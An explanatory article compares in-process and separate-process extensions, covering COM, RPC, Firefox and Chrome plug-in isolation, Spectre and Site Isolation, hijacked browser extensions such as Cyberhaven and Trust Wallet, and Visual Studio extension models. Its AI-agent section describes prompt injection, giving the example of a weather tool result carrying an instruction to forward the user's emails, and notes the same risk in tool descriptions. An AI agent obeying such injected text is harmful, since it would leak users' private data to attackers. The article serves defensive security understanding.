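# In-process and separate-process plug-ins for AI agents, compared with browser and desktop extensions

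## What is the difference between an in-process and a separate-process extension?

An extension is code that adds functions to a program somebody else wrote. Ad blockers extend browsers, and spelling checkers extend editors. Extensions for AI agents are usually called plug-ins, and they give a language model tools to call, such as a weather lookup or a way to send email. The program being extended is the host, and its designers must decide where the extension's code will run. The host can load the code in-process, into its own memory, where it has the host's permissions, or run it as a separate process and exchange messages with it.

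Loading an extension into the program that calls it makes the extension faster, but it also means that the program crashes if the extension misbehaves. *In-Process vs. Out-of-process COM Servers* (Dr. Dobb's, 1998) described this tradeoff for COM, Microsoft's system for connecting separately written components. Browser developers faced the same tradeoff with Flash, developers of desktop programs still make different choices about it, and people who build AI agents now face it too.

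### Processes, address spaces and permissions

A process is a running program and the resources the operating system gives it. On Windows, according to Microsoft's *About Processes and Threads*, these include a range of memory addresses, the program's code, open handles to system objects, a security context, environment variables and at least one thread. A thread is a sequence of instructions being executed. A process can have many threads, and they all share its memory, so an extension that starts its own thread in the host's process is still an in-process extension.

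A process's address space is the memory it can read and write directly. The operating system and the hardware translate the addresses a process uses into physical ones. *The Abstraction*, a chapter of an operating-systems textbook (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2020), gives the example of a process that reads a value from address 0. The value comes from physical address 320 KB, where the process is located in memory. Another process can use address 0 at the same time and reach a different physical location. A faulty write in one process therefore cannot ordinarily change another's memory. For the same reason, a pointer, which is a memory address stored as a value, is useless outside the process it came from.

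Moving an extension out of the host's process changes which memory it can touch, but normally not which files it can open. When a program opens a file, the operating system checks the user account the process runs under, and a new process normally keeps the account of the process that started it. On Linux, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, according to the manual page *credentials(7)*.

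### One call by two routes

Suppose a host has a weather plug-in with one function, get_weather, which takes a place name and returns a line of text.

To run a plug-in's function in-process on Linux, the host opens the plug-in's library file, which loads the code into the host's own address space. The host then looks up the function by name, which returns the function's memory address, according to the Linux manual's *dlsym(3)*, and jumps to that address. To pass the text "San Francisco, CA", the host gives the function the text's address, and the plug-in reads it from there. The function can return its result the same way, without copying. The host's own thread executes the plug-in's instructions until the function returns. During that time, the plug-in's code can also read anything else in the host's memory, including any passwords the host keeps there.

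The other route needs inter-process communication, which means passing messages between processes that share no memory. A common form is the remote procedure call. Birrell and Nelson (1984), in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*, described a version they had built at Xerox for computers on a network, and the same steps serve for two processes on one machine:

1. The host calls a small local function, a stub, that stands in for get_weather.
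2. The stub packs the arguments and the name of the wanted function into a message.
3. The operating system carries the message across, while the thread that made the call waits.
4. The plug-in's process wakes, and a stub on that side unpacks the message and makes an ordinary local call to the real get_weather.
5. The plug-in's stub packs the result into a reply, the host's stub unpacks it, and the waiting thread carries on.

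The packing, or marshaling, can involve more than copying a value. According to Microsoft's *Marshaling Details*, an integer only needs to be copied, but an array must be sent in a specific order so that the other side can rebuild it. If an argument is a pointer, the stub has to copy the data it points to. An in-process extension can read something large in the host, such as an entire open document, directly, while a separate-process extension must either receive a copy or send a message for each piece.

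The programmer may see little difference between the two. *COM Solves the Component Software Problem* describes a design in which the source code of a call looks the same in both cases, although the call goes directly to an in-process component and through a stub to any other component. Birrell and Nelson wanted the same similarity, and noted that their programs would still work if someone removed the stubs and joined the two halves in one machine. Unlike a jump to a function, though, a message can fail to arrive. According to the COM page, programmers should handle such errors from the start.

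A call between processes is slower than a call within one. *Lightweight Remote Procedure Call* (Bershad, Anderson and colleagues, 1990) timed a call between two address spaces on one workstation. The call carried no arguments and did nothing, but it took 464 microseconds, compared with roughly 109 for the hardware operations that no safe call could avoid. The paper examined six systems and traced the excess to running the stubs, copying the message (as many as four times per call), checking the sender, queueing and scheduling. Its redesigned call took 157 microseconds. The paper also expressed concern that designers had responded to the slowness by putting loosely related components into one address space, giving up safety for speed. Processors have become far faster since, but a message between processes still needs much of that work.

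### The agent loop

An AI agent is a language model that a host runs in a loop. The model executes nothing itself. It outputs a structured request, and ordinary code carries it out, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. If a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the host sends the model the question and a tool description, which is text stating what get_weather does and what argument it takes. The model responds with a tool call, such as get_weather with the location "San Francisco, CA" in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. The host then calls the plug-in by one of the two routes above, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools that separate programs offer. The host adds the tool result, 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy, to the context, which is the text the model receives at each step. The model then produces either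 an answer or another tool call. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces a longer request, to document next week's forecast in a spreadsheet, in which the forecast is already in the context when the model writes its call to the spreadsheet tool.

### Three sources of harm

The weather plug-in can do damage by accident. For example, its author may have reserved memory for a seven-day forecast, and the weather service may later start sending eight days. In a language that does not check for this, the plug-in writes the eighth day over whatever is next in memory. A buggy extension like this may crash, hang or quietly corrupt data.

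An attacker who knows about the same bug and can tamper with the service's replies might craft data for an eighth day that makes the plug-in run the attacker's instructions. The attacker would then have hijacked a benign extension through its input, even though its author is honest and the code on disk is still what reviewers approved.

A malicious extension can do harm without a bug, because its author designed it to. Pirch and colleagues cite VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which documented hundreds of malicious third-party "skills" for agents in February 2026. Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes including programs, that users install into agents such as the open-source OpenClaw.

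Crash containment means keeping the host running when an extension fails. Compromise containment means limiting what a malicious or hijacked extension can read, change or send. Compromise containment is much harder because the barrier has to withstand deliberate attempts to get around it as well as accidents caused by bugs.

### Five protections that "isolation" runs together

People use the word "isolation" for several guarantees. In *The Abstraction*, it means that one of two entities can fail without affecting the other. When Pirch and colleagues apply "process isolation" to agents, the term includes keeping one tool's output from influencing the next tool's call. They found no deliberate policy of that kind in any of the four agents they studied, although one runs entirely inside a sandbox, an enforced limit on what code may reach. It seems better to consider each guarantee separately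 and see what a process boundary alone does for it.

| Protection | Ordinary in-process extension | Separate process alone |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety of the host | No | Yes, if the system also blocks debugging access |
| Survival of a crash | Only for errors the host can catch | Yes, if the host handles the lost connection |
| Survival of a hang | No | Partly: the host can kill the process but needs a time limit |
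| Limits on files, network and credentials | No | No: this takes a sandbox |
| Limits on influence over the host's decisions | No | No: results still enter the model's context |

The condition on memory safety matters mostly for hostile code. Solomon, Russinovich and Polze write in *Windows Operating System Internals* that processes cannot corrupt each other's address space "by mistake". A process may still be able to do so on purpose, since operating systems let debuggers inspect other programs. Under the classic settings described in the Linux kernel documentation's *Yama*, a process can attach itself to most others of the same user, so an attacker who has taken over a chat program could extract credentials from the browser. In Linux's mildest restricted mode, a process can by default attach only to its own descendants, so a plug-in cannot attach to the host that started it. The host also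 has to unpack replies with care, because a malformed message that triggers a bug in its unpacking code does its damage in the host's own process.

Crashes are the simplest case. When code makes an invalid memory access, the operating system normally ends the process it runs in, so an in-process plug-in takes the host down with it. The host can catch milder failures from an in-process plug-in, such as an ordinary Python exception. If the plug-in runs in a separate process, the host loses its connection to the plug-in, reports an error and keeps running. Microsoft gives this as a benefit of the newer extension model for Visual Studio, its programming environment. Most extensions in that model run outside the main process and communicate with it by remote procedure call.

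A hang is harder to handle than a crash because nothing signals it. Mozilla's *Firefox/Crash Protection* distinguishes a crash, in which a plug-in terminates, from a freeze, in which it stops responding. Developers have to choose how long the host waits before it treats a plug-in as frozen. Firefox waited 45 seconds before terminating one, and an earlier default was 10. Birrell and Nelson set no time limit in their system. A call could wait forever as long as the machines and the network were working, because, they argued, local calls have no time limit either. A host that waited for its plug-in this way would hang along with it. If the plug-in runs in a separate process, the host can cleanly end that whole process, whereas stopping a stuck thread inside the host's own memory may leave shared data locked or half-written.

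Running an extension in a separate process does not by itself limit its access to files, the network or credentials. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's lighter code editor, extensions run in an "extension host", which Sonar, a maker of code-analysis tools, lists among the editor's processes. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, the extension host has the same permissions as the editor, so an extension can read and write the user's files, make network requests and start other programs. To keep a weather plug-in away from private e-mail, a host also needs a sandbox. Pirch and colleagues say the sandbox should provide a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access and no credentials without an explicit grant. A sandbox does not require a separate process, since WebAssembly, a portable code format, can confine code inside the host's process.

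A plug-in in a separate process can still influence what the host does next. For example, get_weather might return "15 degrees, partly cloudy" followed by an instruction to forward the user's latest e-mails to a stranger. The reply crosses the process boundary as a well-formed message, the host adds it to the context, and the model may act on it. This is prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It can happen even when the plug-in is neither malicious nor faulty, because the plug-in may have accurately relayed a web page that an attacker wrote. A tool description can contain the same kind of instruction, and the host adds it to the context before the model calls any tool.

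Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own context, containing only the data required for that call, and labelling text with its origin. Both measures change how the host assembles the model's input. Running the plug-in in a separate process does not change that input, because the sentence about the e-mails still arrives through the channel the host opened for the forecast.

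## What did browsers gain and pay by moving extensions into separate processes?

Browsers at first ran extensions inside their own process. A native plug-in such as Flash, QuickTime or Silverlight was a library of compiled code that the browser loaded to show video, games or documents in formats it could not handle. Internet Explorer also loaded "browser helper objects", which were in-process COM components. Firefox's older add-ons ran as scripts inside the browser and could call most of its internal functions.

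Until 2010, a crash in Flash, QuickTime or Silverlight crashed the whole Firefox browser, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Firefox Beta Survives Plugin Crashes*. One video could make the user lose every open page. In an early-2000s discussion in Mozilla's bug tracker, one person proposed a simple fix in which the browser would install a signal handler around every call into a plug-in. A signal handler is code that the operating system runs when a program does something illegal, such as touching memory it does not own. The handler would end the plug-in's function and let the browser continue.

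Another commenter replied that this would not help against a plug-in that overwrote valid browser memory. The operating system permits such a write, so it sends no signal, and the browser fails later in code unrelated to the plug-in. The commenter concluded that only a separate process would give real protection.

Another weakness of the old add-ons was how much power they held. *Sentinel* (Onarlioglu, Buyukkayhan and colleagues, 2015) warned that a single flaw in a badly designed add-on could expose the user's whole system. The add-ons were also not isolated from one another. *CrossFire* (2016) showed that a malicious add-on could use the abilities of legitimate ones installed beside it. For example, if a reputable add-on exposed a function for downloading files, the malicious one could call it. The malicious add-on was then hard for a reviewer to spot because it needed no suspicious code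 of its own.

### Firefox moves three plug-ins out

Mozilla released Firefox 3.6.4 on 22 June 2010 with a feature it called crash protection. On Windows and Linux, the browser now ran Flash, QuickTime and Silverlight in a separate process called plugin-container. Mozilla said Mac users had to wait for Firefox 4 because the feature required major changes to the Mac version of the browser. Later versions started a plugin-container process for each plug-in in use, according to Mozilla's *What is plugin-container*.

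When a plug-in crashed, the part of the page it had been drawing stopped working, but the rest of the browser kept running. Mozilla's *Support/OOPP*, a planning page for the release, describes an error message in the plug-in's place that let the user reload the page, send a crash report or read more about the problem. Reloading the page restarted the plug-in, but the user still lost whatever was in progress, such as an unsaved game.

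Firefox originally ended plug-ins that froze for ten seconds, but some healthy web applications needed longer than that to start. 404 Tech Support named FarmVille, a game on Facebook, and the video site Hulu among those that timed out before they finished loading. Within days, Mozilla issued a bug-fix release that raised the limit to 45 seconds. This let FarmVille load, but Firefox now took more than four times as long to end a plug-in that really had frozen.

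Mozilla's crash data suggested that third-party plug-ins caused as many as one in three browser crashes, so crash protection could have reduced Firefox's crashes by at most about a third. The actual reduction in June 2010 was presumably smaller, since the feature covered three plug-ins on two operating systems. Mozilla's *Firefox 3.6.4 with Crash Protection Now Available* reported that beta testing showed a significant reduction in crashes for people watching videos or playing games, but it gave no crash rates before and after.

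Crash protection was also only that. An attacker who took over Flash through a booby-trapped video could still open the user's files.

### Chrome splits each extension in two

When Google introduced Chrome's extension platform in 2009, it tried to contain security compromises as well as crashes. The platform was for a newer kind of extension, written in JavaScript and HTML. Its designers assumed that most extension developers would be well-meaning but not security experts, and that websites would exploit the resulting bugs.

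Suppose an extension shows the definition of any word the user double-clicks. In Chrome's design, the extension's content script runs alongside the web page, notices the double-click and reads the word. It cannot contact a dictionary's server or use the browser's special functions, so it sends the word in a message to the core extension, which runs in another process and has no direct access to web pages. The core extension fetches the definition and sends it back. Each extension's list of permissions names the websites it may contact and the sensitive browser functions it may use, such as bookmarks or browsing history.

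An attacker who starts from a malicious web page therefore has several barriers to get through:

- The page and the content script can both read and change the page's contents, but each has its own JavaScript memory, and they never exchange pointers. Chrome's developers call this arrangement "isolated worlds". It stops the page from calling or replacing the content script's functions.
- If the attacker takes over the content script anyway, the process boundary confines the attack to the page the script was on and to whatever the core extension will do in response to a message.
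- If the attacker takes over the core extension, the browser still refuses any request outside the permission list.

Only 1.4 percent of extensions also included native compiled code, which none of these barriers restricted. Google's staff reviewed those extensions by hand before admitting them to the Chrome Web Store.

Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, checked how well this worked. They examined the network traffic and source code of the 50 most popular extensions and 50 chosen at random. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the 100 extensions and built a working attack for each. Twenty-seven extensions had a flaw in the core, the part with the most power, but only three had one in the content script.

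The process boundary added little protection, because isolated worlds had already stopped nearly all the attacks from web pages that it was meant to contain. Most of the remaining danger came from unencrypted connections, which accounted for 44 of the 50 flaws in core extensions. The core fetched scripts or data over these connections, and anyone on the same public Wi-Fi network could alter them. For example, the core of Google's own dictionary extension fetched definitions without encryption and inserted them into one of its pages in a form that allowed embedded scripts to run. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the split used an extra process per extension to address "a threat that almost does not exist".

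They also examined what would happen if isolated worlds failed. Of the 61 extensions that had a content script without a known flaw, 38 percent would have let an attacker who controlled that script use some of the core's privileges by sending it messages. In four of them, the attacker would have gained all of the core's privileges. AdBlock, for instance, let its content script name a function for the core to run. Its author meant to offer a short list of functions, but the way the core looked up the name also gave access to JavaScript's `eval`, which runs any text as code. An attacker who controlled the content script could therefore run code in the core without breaking the boundary between the processes.

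Some attacks bypassed the split between content scripts and the core extension. A page's title reaches the core extension through the browser's list of tabs, without passing through a content script. An extension called Speeddial copied the titles of recently closed pages into one of its own pages without cleaning them, so a website could have put a script in its title and had it run with the extension's full permissions. Carlini and colleagues found five flaws of this kind.

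The permission list did better. The researchers reasoned that without it, each of the 27 extensions with a flawed core would have exposed everything the browser could do. Under the list, 44 percent of them still gave an attacker access to every website the user visited, and another 30 percent exposed either private data, such as browsing history, or particular sensitive sites. The rest exposed little or nothing.

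The study's finding about the process boundary depends on the kind of attacker, however. The browser's own code maintains isolated worlds inside the process that displays the page, so an attacker who exploits a bug in that code can ignore them. The study looked for bugs in extensions, not bugs in Chrome, so it could hardly have shown the cases where the process boundary helps most.

### Firefox gives up its old add-ons

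Apple's Safari adopted the same platform as Chrome. Mozilla at first tried a less drastic approach, an optional toolkit called the Add-on SDK, or Jetpack, that isolated an add-on's modules from each other and controlled their access to the browser's internals. Developers had to port their add-ons to it, and few did. In one count, only 3.4 percent of the top 1,000 Firefox extensions used it.

Firefox 57, released in November 2017, stopped loading the old add-ons and accepted only WebExtensions, which use a fixed set of browser functions much like Chrome's. Mozilla also moved WebExtensions into a separate process, starting with Windows.

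Extension developers lost direct access to the browser's internal components and to the code that drew its window. Classic Theme Restorer, a popular add-on that brought back Firefox's older toolbar layout, worked by rewriting that window, and no WebExtension function let it do the same. Moving such add-ons into a separate process would have been hard, because every access to the browser's internals would have become a message, and the browser's developers would have had to decide which messages were safe to act on. A fixed set of functions makes that decision manageable, but extensions can't do anything its designers did not foresee until someone adds a function for it.

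Tightening the rules for Chrome extensions also broke working code. Carlini and colleagues proposed banning scripts embedded in an extension's pages and scripts fetched over unencrypted connections. Together, the bans would have prevented 47 of the 50 core flaws. The ban on embedded scripts alone would have broken 79 of the 100 extensions, although all of them could have been adapted without significant changes. From Chrome 18, Google required a policy of this kind for extensions that used the browser's newer features.

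### What a process per website cost in a prototype

The best figures on overhead come from experiments that put websites in separate processes. Browsers isolate extensions in much the same way. In both cases, the browser runs third-party code in a separate process, and that code must go through a more privileged process for anything sensitive.

Gazelle, a research browser from 2009, ran each web origin (a combination of protocol, host name and port) in its own process and also ran plug-ins in separate processes. Only a small central program, the browser kernel, handled the network and the display. The Gazelle prototype used the page-drawing engine of Internet Explorer 7, which made that browser a natural comparison.

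Opening Google's home page in a new tab took 970 milliseconds in Gazelle and 499 in Internet Explorer. The New York Times home page contained a frame from another origin, so Gazelle needed two processes for it. The page took 6,288 milliseconds and 88 megabytes of memory in Gazelle, compared with 3,213 milliseconds and 53 megabytes in Internet Explorer. Moving from one Google page to another needed no new process, and Gazelle did it faster, in 811 milliseconds compared with 1,139 for Internet Explorer.

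Most of the extra time in the New York Times result came from fitting an engine designed for one process into a browser made of many, in an unoptimised prototype, rather than from the process boundary itself. Creating the processes took 120 milliseconds, while a layer that intercepted the old engine's requests and redirected them to the browser kernel took 1,905. Setting up the message channels, which stalled for an unexpectedly long time on first use, took another 533. Once a page was running, a mouse click needed only about 2 milliseconds to cross from the kernel to the page's process.

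Gazelle would also have required changes to existing plug-ins. A plug-in could reach the system only through the browser kernel, so its makers would have had to rewrite it, or somebody would have had to modify the compiled program. The developers were somewhat reassured by a survey of the 100 most popular websites, in which 34 used Flash and none used any other plug-in. Adapting Flash alone would have covered all the plug-in use found in the survey.

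### Why Spectre called for a process boundary

Commercial browsers were slower to separate websites. By the late 2000s many drew pages in sandboxed renderer processes, which kept a malicious page from installing software on the computer. But pages from different sites could still share a renderer process, and the browser relied on checks inside that process to keep one site from reading another's data.

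Those checks were vulnerable to bugs, and in January 2018 researchers disclosed an attack that did not need a bug at all. Spectre exploits the way processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. In a simple version of the attack, a script on a malicious page reads one secret byte as follows:

1. The script asks many times for valid elements of an array, a numbered list of values. The processor learns to expect that the check on the element's number will succeed.
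2. The script asks for an element far beyond the end of the array, where the memory belongs to something else, perhaps another site's page.
3. Before the check has finished, the processor guesses that it will succeed and reads the forbidden byte. It then uses the byte's value to choose which of 256 places in memory to load next.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards the results. The place it loaded remains in its cache, a small store of recently used memory.
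5. The script times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fast one reveals the byte.

Nothing crashes, and the script doesn't change anything that belongs to another page. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) distinguishes this attacker, who can only read memory, from one who has taken over a renderer process and can also send the browser false messages. The first attacker has less power but is harder to stop, because the attack relies on guessing that helps make processors fast, and browser makers cannot simply fix that as they would a bug.

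Browser makers tried two other defences first. Most major browsers tried to make step 5 fail by limiting the accuracy of the timers scripts use to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond, and by disabling a feature for sharing memory between threads that could serve as a precise clock. These changes disrupted legitimate programs, including the web version of AutoCAD, and attackers could still build other clocks or amplify the signal until a coarse clock was enough. The second defence was to have the JavaScript compiler generate code that blocked the dangerous guesses. This slowed some workloads by up to 15 percent, and new variants of the attack that a compiler could hardly prevent kept appearing. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that the approach was impractical.

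Separate processes address the problem by keeping other sites' secrets out of a script's address space, on the assumption that the script can read everything in it. Anny Gakhokidze of Mozilla, quoted by The Hacker News (2021), called the operating system's process separation the only way to provide the memory protection needed against attacks like Spectre, and Mozilla built its own version of this design for Firefox. The same reasoning applies to any host that runs untrusted code beside secrets, and Reis and colleagues mention databases and document editors as programs that may need to change because of it.

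Some related attacks, including several variants of Meltdown, a flaw disclosed alongside Spectre, can read memory belonging to other processes or the operating system despite the process boundary. Only changes to the operating system and the hardware can stop them.

### What Chrome paid for Site Isolation

Chrome's version, Site Isolation, restricts each renderer process to pages from a single site. Google began building it years before Spectre to defend against bugs in the renderer. It was turned on by default for desktop users in Chrome 67, in mid-2018. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* records that Chrome 77 extended it to Android, but only for sites that users log into.

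Reis and colleagues compared two equal-sized groups of Windows users, one with Site Isolation and one without, over two weeks in October 2018. Percentiles in the table refer to measurements ranked from lowest to highest, so the 99th percentile of the process count describes the most heavily loaded browsers.

| Measurement | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, 50th percentile | 4.4 | 6.2 |
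| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total browser memory, 25th percentile | 353 MB | 398 MB |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same, after pressing back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Total memory use rose by 9 to 13 percent, much less than the number of processes did, because each process did less work. Page loads slowed by at most 2.25 percent, even though more than half of all navigations now crossed a process boundary, compared with about 6 percent before. Chrome hid much of the delay by starting the new process while it waited for the network and by keeping a spare process ready. Starting the process during the network wait helps less with the back and forward buttons, because those pages often load from the cache without a network wait.

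These averages depend on how people browse. When the researchers loaded single pages in an otherwise empty browser, memory use rose by 89 percent for a gaming site that needed ten processes. Memory use rises less for ordinary users because they have several tabs open, and frames from the same site can share a process. Chrome also lets extensions share processes with one another to save memory.

The engineering work was a greater burden than the loss of performance. The project took five years, and about 350 contributors added or changed about 450,000 lines of code. Even searching for a word on a page now required coordination, because the page's frames could be in several processes and the browser had to collect the matches without revealing one site's content to another.

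Separate processes also needed rules about what data could enter them. A malicious page can request a private data file from a bank's site as if it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the data would then be in the attacker's address space, where a Spectre attack could read it. Chrome therefore inspects responses from other sites and withholds those that look like private documents or data. Chrome had also allowed content scripts to request data from any site on their extension's permission list. A hijacked renderer process could forge such requests, and the browser could not distinguish them from real ones, so Google began requiring extensions to make cross-site requests from their own process.

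In return, Site Isolation blocked the effects of two bugs, reported in the six months after the launch, that would otherwise have let one site read another's data. Chrome had received nine reports of such bugs in the six months before. These numbers are small, but Reis and colleagues counted 94 such bugs reported from 2014 to 2018, and the design generally makes bugs of this type harmless on desktop computers.

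### Extensions that stole with permission

All of this protects extensions from web pages and web pages from one another, but it offers much less protection against malicious extensions. Carlini and colleagues excluded these, arguing that stopping them requires completely different measures, such as warnings, user education and scans of the extension store.

Attackers have reached people who already use a trusted extension by taking over its updates. On 24 December 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, followed a link in a fraudulent e-mail and authorised an application called "Privacy Policy Extension" to manage the company's Chrome Web Store account, without revealing a password to the attacker. Cyberhaven (2024) reported that the attacker then uploaded an altered copy of the company's extension, which passed Google's security review and reached some of the company's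 customers as an update.

In the altered extension, a new content script waited until the user visited Facebook, then gathered the user's access token and details of any advertising accounts. It sent messages to the extension's background script, which made the network requests. These messages crossed Chrome's process boundary between the two scripts just as they would in a legitimate extension. The stolen data also included Facebook cookies, which can let an attacker pose as a logged-in user. According to Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025), outside investigators had identified over 30 other extensions, with more than 2.6 million users in total, that the same campaign might have compromised.

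Hostile code can also get into a popular extension without a hijacked account. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (July 2026) reported that researchers had found hidden code in ModHeader, an extension with over 1.6 million downloads. The code was switched off by default, but it could collect the domains a user visited and send them to a remote server every day.

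The theft from users of Trust Wallet, a program for holding cryptocurrency, was more direct. In November 2025 a wave of attacks on widely used programming packages exposed its developers' secrets, including the key for publishing to the Chrome Web Store. The attacker used the key to submit version 2.68 of the wallet extension, bypassing the company's internal checks. This version passed the store's review and reached users on 24 December.

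A wallet extension stores each user's seed phrase, a series of words from which anyone can work out all the wallet's private keys. It encrypts the phrase and decrypts it when the user unlocks the wallet with a password or fingerprint. BlockSec's *#7 Trust Wallet Incident* (2026) found that the attacker had added code that ran once the user unlocked the wallet. The code went through every wallet in the extension, copied the decrypted phrases into a field named "errorMessage", and sent them off as if they were usage statistics. The receiving server's address resembled one of Trust Wallet's own. Trust Wallet identified 2,520 drained wallets and losses of about $8.5 million.

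The attacker did not need to read another process's memory, because the extension had just decrypted the phrases in its own memory at the user's request, and a wallet has to send data to a server anyway. The permission list also restricted the attacker less than it would have restricted a malicious web page. A page that hijacks a running extension can use only the permissions the extension's author requested, whereas an attacker who publishes an update supplies the whole package, including the permission list. Chrome asks users to approve updates that request significantly wider access, so an attacker has a good reason to steal only what the extension could already reach.

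The remedies came from outside the browser. Independent researchers noticed the thefts and traced the attacker's wallets, and some flooded the attacker's server with traffic to keep more phrases from reaching it. Trust Wallet disabled the stolen key and republished the last clean version, 2.67, as 2.69.

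## Why do some desktop programs still load extensions in-process?

Mozilla dropped support for Firefox's old add-ons in a single release, and users lost the ones that depended on the browser's internals. Microsoft has moved more slowly with Visual Studio. Developers can use an older kit to write extensions that run inside the editor's process, or a newer kit meant mainly for extensions that run outside it. Most extensions still use the older kit.

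### What the old kit gives an extension

In-process extensions "can do just about anything", according to Microsoft's *Avoiding Memory Leaks in Visual Studio Editor Extensions*. For example, an extension can register to be notified whenever the user opens a document. Visual Studio then passes it the text view, the object that displays the document on screen. Through the text view, the extension can reach the document's full text, its undo history, and whatever other extensions have added to the display. These are the same objects the editor uses, so the extension doesn't need to copy them or exchange messages with the editor to access them.

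With this access, small mistakes can cause serious problems. In Microsoft's example, an extension stores the most recent text view in a variable. Visual Studio keeps that part of the extension in memory until the user restarts the program, so it can't free the text view or anything the view refers to. If the user closes one solution (a group of related projects) and opens another, both may stay in memory. A separate-process extension could not make this particular mistake, because it never receives the text view itself.

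### Why Microsoft began a second model

Microsoft's *The Future of Visual Studio Extensions* (2020) announced a plan to move extensions out of the editor's process. Existing extensions had "minimal restrictions" on how they could affect the editor and each other, so a faulty one could corrupt or crash Visual Studio. Microsoft also wanted extensions to work in GitHub Codespaces, where a developer's projects are on a remote machine. The old extension kit was poorly suited to this because it gave extensions unrestricted access to the editor and had few functions that let a caller keep working while it waited for an answer.

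Microsoft says the new model, VisualStudio.Extensibility, keeps extensions from crashing Visual Studio or blocking its window, and lets users install most of them without a restart. The redesign was also a chance to replace the old kit's inconsistent functions and outdated documentation, which extension authors had complained about.

Microsoft's list of the new model's benefits does not include limits on what an extension may reach.

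### "None of them"

In December 2023 a developer checked which of their existing extensions they could rewrite for the new model and "came to the conclusion that it's none of them". DevClass reported the comment and a reply from Bertan Aygun, a principal software engineer at Microsoft, who said Microsoft would love to cover everything the old kit could do, but that this was "not a trivial amount of work". The old kit covered a vast range of features, and for each one Microsoft had to design new functions that were easy to use and worked from another process.

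The replacement for windows and buttons shows what that involves. An in-process extension can create its own window inside Visual Studio and run code whenever the user clicks something. In the new model, as Microsoft's *Why Remote UI* explains, the extension sends a description of the window, and Visual Studio builds it. The data shown in the window stays in the extension's process, and Visual Studio uses a stand-in that copies changes between the two processes. Only certain types of data can be copied this way. The extension can't use its own custom controls or attach ordinary event handlers, which are functions that run when the user does something.

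Delays also create bugs that in-process code would not have. Suppose the user types a name and clicks a button that displays a greeting. The extension's code runs slightly later, in another process, so the user may have started typing a different name before the code reads the first one. Microsoft's remedy is to send the name along with the click. If the greeting needs a first name and a last name from two boxes, the extension has to read both before doing anything that involves waiting.

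Similar limits apply to services that extensions and the editor provide to each other. According to Microsoft's *Provide a brokered service*, an interface that has to work between processes typically can't have properties, which let a program read a value from an object as if it were a local variable. Most or all of its functions must also let the caller do other work while it waits for a result.

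Microsoft has been gradually adding missing features to the new model. According to its announcements, the model gained settings in September 2024 and CodeLens, which displays notes above pieces of code, in November. Taggers, which attach information to stretches of text, followed in February 2025, and text classification, used for colouring code, in May. In its April 2026 overview, Microsoft still called the model a preview, though most of its functions were stable, and said it would "eventually" support any extension the old kit could.

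Until then, an extension that needs a function the new kit lacks can use both kits by running inside the editor. Its developer enables this by setting a property called RequiresInProcessHosting to true. Microsoft's *Using VisualStudio.Extensibility SDK and VSSDK together* recommends this approach for new extensions that need functions from both kits. They get the new kit's tidier interface but not the crash protection that was the main reason for the new model.

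Microsoft acknowledged in *Performance improvements to MEF-based editor productivity extensions* (February 2026) that most Visual Studio extensions still used the older, in-process development kit. It has also made that kit easier to keep using. Visual Studio 2026 runs extensions built for the 2022 version without changes, according to Microsoft's *Modernizing Visual Studio Extension Compatibility* (2025), and version 18.5 added new build tools for in-process extensions. Developers whose extensions already work therefore have little immediate reason to rewrite them.

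### Seven years to move one extension

ReSharper, a JetBrains extension for Visual Studio, analyses code as the user types, completes words, finds errors and reorganises programs. JetBrains' *Where we are with “out of process” ReSharper* (2019) described an ongoing effort to move this work into a separate process. One motive was memory. Visual Studio was then a 32-bit program, so it could use only about 2 to 2.5 GB however much the computer had, and ReSharper had to share that with everything else in the process. Visual Studio 2022 was a 64-bit program, which removed that motive, but ReSharper was still making the editor freeze.

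JetBrains already ran most of ReSharper's code in a separate process in Rider, its own editor, which it had released in 2017. It owned both halves of Rider and could change either one to make them work together. But it could not change Visual Studio, and it had spent 15 years building ReSharper on the assumption that the two shared a process.

ReSharper needs information such as which projects, files and settings a solution contains. It used to collect this by going through the whole solution with Visual Studio's own functions, one item at a time, on the UI thread, which draws the window and responds to the keyboard. Each item became an object that other parts of ReSharper used directly. If JetBrains had simply turned each of these calls into a message, a large solution would have needed a great many messages, and the editor would have had to wait for each one. JetBrains instead created small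 descriptions of the items that could be sent in bulk and compared with a stored copy in the background. It later worked on reading the project files without going through Visual Studio.

Typing was harder still. JetBrains' *The Road to Out-of-Process ReSharper* (2023) explains what happened inside Visual Studio at every keystroke:

1. ReSharper asked for exclusive access to its model of the user's code, which meant interrupting its background analysis.
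2. It worked out whether to help, for instance by adding a closing bracket.
3. Visual Studio put the character into the document, and ReSharper finished its own changes.
4. ReSharper gave up its exclusive access, and the background work resumed.

This took less than 20 milliseconds on average. But in a large file, finding the right place for a bracket could require ReSharper to reread most of the code, and the editor could not respond to the user until ReSharper had finished. If Visual Studio still waited for the answer, moving that work to another process would have made the delay longer by the time needed to send two messages.

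JetBrains therefore had to let the character appear immediately and have ReSharper process it afterwards. But someone can type a second bracket before ReSharper has finished processing the first. In the design JetBrains described, ReSharper keeps a log of changes. It reverses the second bracket, applies the result of the first, and then puts the second bracket into the updated text. JetBrains also had to handle undo carefully, because ReSharper users expect one press of Ctrl+Z to remove its automatic formatting and another to remove the character they typed.

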